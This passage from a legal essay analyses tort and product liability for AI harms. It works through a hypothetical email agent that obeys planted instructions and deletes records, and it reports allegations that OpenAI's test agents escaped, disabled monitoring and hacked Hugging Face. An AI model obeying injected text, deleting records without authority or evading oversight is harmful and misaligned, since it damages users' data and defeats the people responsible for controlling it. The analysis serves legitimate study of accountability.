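Introducing the factors one at a time is one way to get shares that add up to the total rise. The deletion rate is 1% with the old model and no planted text, and 30% with the new model and the planted text, so the rise to divide is 29 percentage points. How much each factor adds depends on which one is introduced first.

| Order | Added by the attack | Added by the new version |
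|---|---|---|
| Attack first | 5 − 1 = 4 points | 30 − 5 = 25 points |
| New version first | 30 − 3 = 27 points | 3 − 1 = 2 points |
| Average of both orders | 15.5 points | 13.5 points |

Epidemiologists have used this kind of averaging for years. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. Counting smoking first leaves only 10 percentage points for dust. Averaging each factor's share over every possible order removes the advantage of being counted first, and the averages always add up to the joint total. Economists call the result the Shapley value, a method of dividing the proceeds of joint work.

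The average looks more precise than it is. The attack alone adds 4 points to the original rate, and the new version alone adds 2. The other 23 points appear only when both are present, and averaging assigns half of them to each. That is a reasonable convention, but the reruns don't show that the attack caused half of the joint effect. They also don't show that the attack's part was larger, because its two-point lead depends on a comparison of 10 deletions with 6, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

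The shares also depend on which factors the investigator counts. The agent could delete the records only because somebody had given it permission to. If the investigator adds permission as a third factor and assumes that there would be no deletions without it, averaging over all six orders gives permission 11.7 points, the attack 9.7 and the new version 8.7. Permission is now the largest factor, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A developer would therefore have good reason to include permission, which the company that granted it would have good reason to leave out.

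*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing groups of agents, gives each cause of a harm a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, which avoids the problem of dividing responsibility among the causes. If two causes were both necessary for the harm, each scores 1, and if either would have been enough without the other, each scores 0.5. This is more faithful to how causes work but less convenient for a court that has to divide damages.

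### From causal shares to fault

The figures for the deleted-records case would refute an attacker's claim that the agent would probably have deleted the records anyway, and a developer's claim that its new version made no difference. They would also help the supplier decide whether to go back to the old model.

Whether a factor was a cause is still a separate question from how large a share it gets. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* (Ellenberg, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes using averaged shares to assess claims in Israel. In its example, a construction worker with lung cancer had smoked and inhaled silica dust, and about 45% is assigned to the dust. Under a standard of "more likely than not" the worker would get nothing, but under one that requires a contribution of at least 20% he might get partial compensation. Choosing between those standards is a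 legal question that better statistics would not settle.

A causal share also does not measure fault. In the asbestos example, the American Law Institute keeps the medical figures the same and changes only whether the worker was negligent to smoke. The asbestos company is liable for the whole loss unless the worker was negligent, in which case a court divides the loss between them according to their comparative responsibility.

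*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault among an AI system's deployer, user and victim, lists three considerations besides causal contribution: whether the party intended to contribute, whether it ought to have prevented the harm, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. The attacker in the deleted-records case acted on purpose, and few people would reduce the attacker's blame to 15.5 parts in 29 just because the new model was easier to fool.

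The developer could be seriously or only slightly at fault for the same 13.5 points. The fault would be serious if the developer had run this comparison before release, seen the deletion rate rise from 5% to 30%, and released the new version anyway. Happe and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an agent's maker builds in good safeguards and somebody later installs a more capable model that gets around them in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They argue that the maker would still have contributed causally to the harm, but there would be much less reason to blame the maker.

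## Deciding negligence when the exact act was unpredictable

A developer might see its new version's deletion rate rise from 5% to 30% and release it anyway. It could still truthfully say that nobody could have predicted which records the model would delete, or when. Whether this helps in a negligence case depends on what a reasonable developer had to foresee. Foreseeability can affect whether the developer owed a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the harm is within the scope of its liability.

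Duty is usually easy to establish when careless conduct injures someone or damages their property, but harder when the loss is purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. A human salesperson would be liable for the fraud. But the agent is not a legal person, and the developer owed no duty to protect the customer from a purely financial loss, so nobody is liable. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by recognizing a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it. The deleted-records case may raise the same problem, because it is not settled whether lost data counts as property damage or as a purely financial loss.

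### What a developer has to foresee

Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, not the exact way it happened. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver veered off a street near Los Angeles and hit a telephone booth before Charles Bigbee, who saw the car coming, could get out. Nobody could have predicted that this driver would crash there that night, but the California Supreme Court still let the case go to a jury, partly because the booth stood close to a busy road and a car had hit an earlier booth in the same place. The court explained that a harm can be foreseeable without being probable if it is likely enough that a thoughtful person would take account of it.

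A measured failure rate is the same kind of evidence as the earlier crash. If tests show that a model follows planted instructions to delete records in 30% of runs, such deletions are a foreseeable kind of harm, even though sampling makes each one unpredictable. Harm can also be foreseeable at a much lower rate if the product is popular, because some harm is practically certain over enough uses.

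Whether harm was foreseeable depends a lot on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. Almost no harm is foreseeable if the description is as narrow as "deletion of archived invoices after an email in Portuguese", and almost all harm is if it is as broad as "harm caused by AI". A description such as "deleting records without the owner's authority" seems about right, because a careful developer could test for that and guard against it.

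Some cases will be difficult even with a sensible description. Few deployers could have guessed that training a model to write insecure code would also make it give malicious advice. Now that researchers have published this result, a deployer who fine-tunes a model without checking for such effects has less of an excuse.

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, including what reasonable testing would have revealed. A harm can therefore be foreseeable even if the developer chose not to test for it. In practice, though, victims find it harder to prove what a missing test would have found than to produce the results of a test the developer ran.

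### Weighing precautions against the expected loss

Foreseeing a harm does not make it careless to go ahead, or nobody could sell cars. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size, it is careless to leave the precaution out when

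B < P × L.

More exactly, the burden has to be less than the expected loss the precaution would prevent. Suppose the developer in the deleted-records case expects attackers to send its customers 20 emails a year with planted instructions to delete records, and each deletion costs $100,000. At a rate of 30%, the new version would delete records about six times a year, for an expected loss of $600,000. The developer could consider three precautions, whose costs here are invented.

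| Precaution | Yearly cost | Deletions prevented | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the old version | $700,000 in lost benefits | 5 | $500,000 |
| Make the new version ask before deleting in bulk | $100,000 | 5 | $500,000 |
| Also have a person read every email first | $900,000 | 0.8 | $80,000 |

On these figures, it was reasonable to release the new version but careless to release it without the confirmation step. The developer did not have to pay for people to read the emails, even though this would have prevented some deletions. The confirmation step would have prevented five in six deletions, so a victim could also show that its absence more likely than not caused the loss.

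The first row depends on counting the new version's benefits, many of which go to people other than the developer. Ramakrishnan sees the ability to count such benefits as a major advantage of negligence over stricter forms of liability, which may lead developers to withhold useful capabilities.

The calculation also works for rare failures. If a model causes a $50,000 loss once in 100,000 uses, the expected loss is 50 cents per use, so it is careless to omit a complete fix that costs 20 cents per use. If the fix has a fixed cost, the number of uses matters. Spending $200,000 to prevent $500,000 of losses over a million uses is worthwhile, but the same fix would prevent only $5,000 of losses for a small developer whose model gets 10,000 uses. This partly answers Howard's concern about the cost of liability, although a small developer would still have to pay lawyers to make the argument.

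These results are only as reliable as the estimates, and OpenAI's forecast for one fault was too low by a factor of 21. A court should judge a developer by the forecast it could reasonably have made at the time, so an honest estimate that proved far too low may be a good defence. The formula also requires a price for injuries and deaths, which many people find objectionable. California judges ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, so juries do not have to do this arithmetic.

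### When someone else commits the crime

Developers often argue that a criminal's deliberate act ended their own responsibility. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* deals with the argument in three sections:

- Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, somebody else's misconduct.
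- Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.
- Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act, such as a crime, is also a factual cause of the harm.

Suppose a landlord ignores a broken lock on the front door of a block of flats, and a burglar walks in and attacks a tenant. The burglar acted freely and is far more to blame. But the landlord needed to fix the lock to keep such people out, so the attack does not release the landlord from liability. It would make little sense to require a precaution against crime and then let a crime excuse anyone who neglected it.

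The same reasoning applies to the deleted-records case. The new version was risky largely because an outsider could plant instructions in an email, so an outsider doing so is not a superseding cause. The result would be different if the agent deleted an employee's appointment, so she drove home an hour early and a drunk driver hit her. The deletion would be a factual cause of her injuries, but the risk of drunk driving did not make the release careless.

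Jailbreaks are likely to produce closer cases. If a user gets dangerous help by adding "this is for a novel", the developer should have guarded against that kind of misuse. If the attacker spent months finding a method no researcher had anticipated, the developer may well win, probably because its safeguards were reasonable and it therefore didn't breach its duty.

When the model acts without any attacker, there is no independent wrongdoer to blame. A defendant might try to treat the model as one, as Air Canada did with its chatbot.

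### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral in November 2022 and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which said customers could not apply after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

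In February 2024, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on the linked page. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

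Neither side had to show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether it would do so again. Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care over the accuracy of its statements, and it offered almost no evidence that it had taken any. The decision does not make every chatbot error negligent. A company with careful test results, a very low error rate and a clear warning would have a better defence. The decision also does not bind other courts. Because it concerns a deployer's statements to its own customer, it is of little help in judging the liability of the underlying model's developer.

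### What AB 316 forbids and allows

Supporters of California's AB 316 used the Air Canada case to argue for the law. The bill added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

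The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded both sides' arguments in May 2025. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, did not want to wait decades for courts to decide who is responsible when an AI harms someone. It pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product rules as a corner shop. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill limited what defendants could plead before anyone had worked out how to divide liability among model makers, application makers and users. It predicted that a surge in lawsuits would discourage investment.

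TechNet, another industry group, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so create something close to strict liability. The committee answered that the bill left the basis of liability unchanged and removed only a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

The committee's summary of the bill at that stage mentions only the barred defence. The final law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault, which answers most of TechNet's objection. A plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other basis for liability.

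However, keeping foreseeability leaves a gap for courts to deal with. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had expected defendants to argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, and thought the bill would stop them. Under the final wording, a developer cannot plead that its agent deleted the records on its own, but it can apparently offer evidence that no reasonable developer would have expected the deletion. The two arguments may rely on the same facts. The wording is also slightly odd, because causation and foreseeability are normally things the plaintiff has to prove, not affirmative defences. A known failure rate undermines the second argument too, so the difference matters less when there is one.

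Plaintiffs are already citing the law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September suit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology over the attack on Hugging Face. The group wants an injunction, not damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group also alleges OpenAI's staff caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness. Knowledge or wilful blindness would be much harder to prove than carelessness.

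### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the same attack. The state alleges unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). Neither is a negligence claim, but the suit depends on many of the same facts.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

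These two allegations are consistent. A developer that cannot predict what its agents will do has more reason to isolate them, just as someone who knows that a dog bites at unpredictable moments has more reason to keep it on a lead. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

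The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Incidents before July would be good evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, while later ones could only help justify a court order. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any resulting profits, compensate people who lost money and pay $2,500 for each violation.

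OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Pusateri also pointed to the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards.

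The objection to being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have confirmed similar incidents. Four days before the state filed its case, a group of nonprofits filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

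"Everyone has this problem" is a weak defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. American courts still treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can find that the custom itself was careless.

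*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, which helped investigate the attack, testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them. If OpenAI roughly followed industry custom, that counts in its favour. But a jury could reasonably compare the cost of cutting off internet access with the likely losses from a break-in and conclude that the whole industry was careless.

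OpenAI's reply may also hurt its case, because the attack was easier to foresee if every major lab had identified the problem before July. The reply would hurt it much less if the labs identified the problem only afterwards, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer to California's complaint, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

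### Dividing the loss when nobody can find the attacker

Suppose the company in the deleted-records case loses $100,000 and sues the developer. The attacker has disappeared, and the company was careless to let the agent delete everything and to keep no backups. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the developer and 15% to the company. How much the developer pays depends on how the law treats the attacker's share.

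| Rule | Developer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| The jury compares only the careless parties (25 to 15) | $62,500 | $37,500 |
| The developer also covers the attacker's share | $85,000 | $15,000 |

American states differ on this. Since 1986, California has made each defendant jointly liable for economic losses, such as repair costs and lost income, but liable only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as distress. Lost business records are an economic loss, so the developer would probably owe $85,000 in California. It could recover the attacker's share only by finding the attacker. A contract between the parties might limit the amount, as software contracts often do.

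The difference is large when a victim's losses are mainly non-economic. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's car park. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. A California appeals court held that the bar owed only 20% of the customer's non-economic damages.

The American Law Institute recommends making a careless party cover the attacker's share if it was at fault for failing to protect the victim from that specific kind of deliberate wrong. Otherwise, the careless party would pay less when the attacker was more wicked, even though its job was to guard against wicked people. Someone has to bear the missing attacker's share, and in this case the company was less at fault than the developer. One can still object that a developer with 25% of the fault pays 85% of the loss mostly because it is the only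 wrongdoer anyone can find, and this objection is stronger when the developer's share of the fault is 2%.

Under AB 316, a California defendant can still ask the jury to assign fault to the attacker, the supplier or the company. It presumably cannot ask the jury to assign a share to the model, because the model is not a "person or entity". The victim would have nobody to collect that share from.

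### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that measures a 30% deletion rate can fix the problem, but it has also created evidence for anyone who later sues. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks.

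Boone notes that in California's suit, the attorney general cited OpenAI's own October report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less would have been safer. But the state is also suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public and withholding information, so publishing less is also legally risky. Anthropic's September account of its security tests shows that some companies will publish damaging findings about their own models despite the risk of lawsuits.

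In California, a plaintiff generally cannot use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, partly because allowing this would discourage improvements. OpenAI's tighter controls since July therefore should not count as an admission of earlier carelessness. Test results have no equally broad protection, and creating one would deprive victims of some of their best evidence.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule that might help. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This is meant to save victims the cost of finding such evidence. The rule might also encourage testing, since a developer facing a jury would want records showing that it had been careful. But records showing that it knowingly left a serious fault unfixed would still hurt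 its case. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and wants regulators or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate risks before harm occurs.

### Operator or developer

Liability also affects how much care each party takes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents an economic model of a developer and an operator, such as an architect or a doctor, who uses an AI's recommendation to decide whether to do something risky. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but the operator cannot see how much. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some of the AI's errors.

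In a hypothetical example, a project earns the operator $10,000 but has a 20% chance of causing $100,000 of harm to other people. The AI has reliable information 80% of the time and otherwise makes a recommendation at random. When it recommends going ahead, there is a 13.5% chance that it was guessing. A check that catches half of these guesses would stop the project after about 6.8% of recommendations to go ahead. Each stop would avoid an expected net loss of $10,000 (the $20,000 of expected harm minus the $10,000 earned), so the check is worth about $680 per recommendation to go ahead.

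If the check costs $400, an operator who is liable for the harm will pay for it. If the developer is liable and the operator has no reputation to protect, the operator has no reason to check, because it earns $10,000 by going ahead in any case. But when the operator is liable, the developer has no financial reason to improve the AI, because the developer does not pay for the errors and buyers cannot see the improvement.

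De Chiara and colleagues find that making the operator liable can be better only if it leads the operator to check. In the example, if the AI becomes reliable 95% of the time, the check is worth only about $160, less than its $400 cost. Making the developer liable is then better, so that the developer keeps improving the AI. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves.

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, better technology can make things worse if it leads operators to stop checking too soon, and the developer may invest less in accuracy when operators are better at checking. Making the developer liable can also reduce the use of AI, because operators who expect to skip the checks may fear for their reputations. A compromise in which the operator escapes liability by checking performs well in the model, but courts would need to be able to verify that the check took place.

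The model is purely theoretical, and real developers also have reputations to protect. It also assumes that a person decides whether to act on each recommendation. An agent that deletes records without asking gives its operator no chance to decide, which weakens the case for making the operator liable. But the operator could still have limited the agent's permissions, a kind of precaution the model does not cover.

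Much of the case for developer liability in the model depends on the assumption that buyers cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary products, which found that making users solely liable can work well if they can afford to pay and can see what the manufacturer has spent on safety. Published failure rates would give AI buyers some of that information, but a developer worried about lawsuits has reason not to collect them.

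## Deciding whether unstable behaviour is a product defect

A developer that never measures how often its model fails is harder to sue for negligence, because the victim has to show what reasonable testing would have found. Strict product liability avoids part of this problem, because the maker can be liable even if it was careful. But the victim must first persuade the court that a model or chatbot is a product, then prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

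### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and power tools. American courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products, and one court declined to apply strict liability to the *Dungeons & Dragons* game books for this reason. Courts are split on apps and websites. A California court found Facebook more like a service, while a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product after a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

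The best-known AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself after long conversations with chatbots that play fictional characters on the companion app Character.AI. She sued the company in a federal court in Florida, claiming among other things that the app was defectively designed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that the chatbot was software, not a tangible good, and that the app was a service.

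In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claim go ahead. She held that the app is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters said and about how the company built the app, including its lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that even if the conversations did the harm, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

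She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and helped to integrate it. Developers whose models run inside other companies' products could face the same claim.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites the case as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design from social media to AI. That is a lot to conclude from one early ruling. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

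The line between design and expression is also hard to draw for a language model. A developer's training choices affect how often the model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, but the encouragement consists of words. It seems better to treat the tendency as design, since the developer can measure and change it, even if a court treats individual sentences as expression. The problem is smaller for agents, because deleting a customer's records does not express an idea.

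### The suits against OpenAI

Several families have brought similar claims against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company in California that August, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI denies responsibility. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is defective.

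On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. The state has also opened a criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten civil claims, including two for strict product liability, one alleging a design defect and the other a failure to warn.

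Florida alleges that OpenAI sells a product that "functions unreliably" while falsely representing it as reliable. This is the state's closest allegation to one about instability, but it is made under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, where the wrong is partly the false representation. Florida's design claim focuses on particular harms, such as teenage addiction and suggestions about self-harm or violence. So a win for Florida would not necessarily establish that unstable behaviour is a defect in itself.

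### A rare output as a faulty unit

The American Law Institute divides product defects into three kinds: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of 100,000. The bottler is liable for any injury the crack causes, however good its quality control was, and cannot defend itself by showing that finding the last cracked bottle would have cost too much. Someone harmed by an output that a model produces once in 100,000 uses would want this rule to apply.

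The victim could argue that each output is a separate unit of the product, like a single bottle. An answer that encourages suicide departs from OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution about as clearly as a cracked bottle departs from the bottler's specification.

The comparison with a cracked bottle probably fails, however, because only one bottle has the crack, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same small tendency to produce the harmful answer. The software that picks tokens at random is also working as designed. The Model Spec and the constitution are closer to aims than to blueprints. A whole line of cars that roll over too easily has a design defect, not thousands of manufacturing defects, even though no carmaker wants its cars to roll over. If the product is instead the output, the claim is about words, which Judge Conway left outside product liability.

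Language models can have manufacturing defects. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Those servers were not running the product as Anthropic had designed it. An investigator could look for this kind of fault by running the same log on a correctly configured server and comparing how often the error occurs on each.

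### What consumers expect

If a rare harmful output is a matter of design, courts have two main tests for whether the design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. Florida argues in its complaint that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence.

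Customers can know that a product sometimes fails without accepting the failure. Everyone knows that brakes occasionally fail, but a driver whose brakes fail on a new car has still received less safety than drivers expect. The same reasoning applies if OpenAI replies that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A problem with the test is that expectations fall as a fault becomes notorious. A developer whose agents were well known for deleting files could argue that no customer expected anything better.

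Advertising can raise expectations further. The Florida Attorney General notes that Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

California limits the consumer expectations test to products whose users know from everyday experience how safe they should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), its Supreme Court held that jurors could not use the test to judge how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, because people don't learn this from ordinary experience. Jurors probably know without an expert that a chatbot should not coach a child in suicide, but they are less likely to know how often an agent should resist instructions planted in an email.

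### Risks, benefits and a safer design

The other approach weighs a design's risks against its benefits, usually by asking whether the maker could have used a safer, reasonable alternative. The comparison is much the same as in Learned Hand's negligence formula, but the jury judges the product rather than the maker's conduct.

In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that never measured its model's failure rate would struggle to prove this. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to test, which partly offsets their fear that test results will be used as evidence against them.

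A more stable design is not always safer. Setting the temperature to zero or making a server's calculations repeatable may reduce variation, but it leaves consistent errors in place. A victim usually has a better case arguing for some other change, such as further training, narrower permissions or a confirmation step before the agent deletes anything. The value of randomness also depends on the product. It gives variety to someone who wants ten story ideas, but is of little use to a business that wants its invoices filed.

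An investigator with the log and the model can test an alternative design by replaying the incident hundreds of times with the proposed safeguard in place, whereas an engineer can only approximate a particular car crash. This requires a specific proposal. Florida suggests in its complaint that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without its "harm-causing features" and listened to its own safety researchers, but neither suggestion is specific enough for an expert to test. A claim that the product should end role-play when a teenager describes a suicide plan would be much easier to check.

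Florida may be able to win without proposing a safer design, because its Supreme Court ruled in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a victim can rely on consumer expectations to prove a design defect and doesn't have to show that a safer design existed.

### Warnings

A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if the maker fails to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. Unpredictability is a poor excuse for not warning, because a developer can disclose how often a failure occurs without knowing which users it will affect. A business deciding whether to let an agent delete files learns little from the accurate warning "This model can make mistakes". A warning such as "In our tests, this agent followed instructions hidden in emails 30% of the time" would help the business to limit permissions or keep backups.

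The victim must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. A user who ignored the existing warnings, or already knew of the danger, may lose. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and the judge accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed.

Warnings do little for people who never see them, such as the target of a fake nude image, who has no chance to read the image generator's terms of use. A maker also generally can't rely on a warning when it could reasonably have designed the danger out. A company that replaces the model in a live product may need to issue new warnings, because a customer who tested the old version has no reason to expect the new one to behave differently.

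### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

When nobody can explain why a product failed, the American Law Institute's malfunction rule lets a jury infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. If a new refrigerator catches fire while standing untouched in a kitchen, its owner does not have to identify the faulty wire. This rule is already part of product law and is separate from the negligence rule that Ramakrishnan proposes.

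Courts have applied similar reasoning to software. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a claim against Toyota over a car's sudden acceleration proceed towards trial, even though the driver's experts could not identify the precise software fault.

The rule suits random failures because a victim doesn't have to reproduce the failure or say which calculation went wrong. But the first condition is easier to meet for some failures than others. An agent that wipes a folder when asked to rename a file has plainly malfunctioned. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer to a difficult medical question may not have malfunctioned, since a reasonably designed chatbot would also get some difficult questions wrong.

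To meet the second condition, the victim has to address other possible causes, such as a vague instruction, a planted email or a change made by the deployer. The main evidence is the log, which the company that made or runs the product often controls.

### Defect in the deleted-records case

The email agent's new model deleted records in 30% of reruns with the planted text and in 3% of those without it. The tests use these rates differently.

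| Test | Evidence | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from intended design | Every copy of the new model has the same tendency | Weak, unless the supplier was running a faulty copy |
| Consumer expectations | Buyers would not expect an email agent to obey strangers | Fairly good, but a court may find the question too technical |
| Risk against benefit | A $100,000 confirmation step would prevent $500,000 of losses | Strong |
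| Failure to warn | The rate with planted text rose from 5% to 30% | Strong, if the company would have limited the agent's permissions |
| Malfunction | The log already explains the deletion | Of little use here |

The malfunction rule would be more useful if no one had planted the email. The company would then have lost its records for no apparent reason, and the 3% rate would show that the new model sometimes does this without an attacker.

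The company could bring these claims against the supplier that sold the agent, and against the developer as the maker of a component. But American product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses, so the company would have to persuade the court that the records were property. If it failed, it would have to rely mainly on its contract.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) answers some of these questions. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release, so an older product can come under the new rules when its maker replaces its model.

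Under Article 4, software is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. Under the directive's recitals, or introductory notes, the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer, but information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column was not a defective product, though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Whether harmful advice from a chatbot counts as information or as software behaviour is unsettled, much as it was in *Garcia*.

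Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can be entitled to more safety than experience has taught them to expect, so a product gains no advantage from being known to be unsafe. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

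A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within the maker's control. Even where the defence remains available, it would rarely cover failures caused by random sampling, because a model that fails once in 100,000 uses already had that tendency when it was released.

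The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

- If the victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect.
- The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume whatever the victim has shown to be likely.

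The maker can rebut each presumption. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complexity, and under them a victim need not explain how an AI system works to benefit from the last rule. It is less clear whether a court could order a developer to rerun a model, because a rerun would create new evidence rather than disclose existing evidence.

Article 11 also protects a maker if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, at release or while the product remained under the maker's control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence could have helped a deployer faced with emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it. It should not work for a failure that ordinary repeated testing would have revealed, even if nobody could have predicted when it would next occur.

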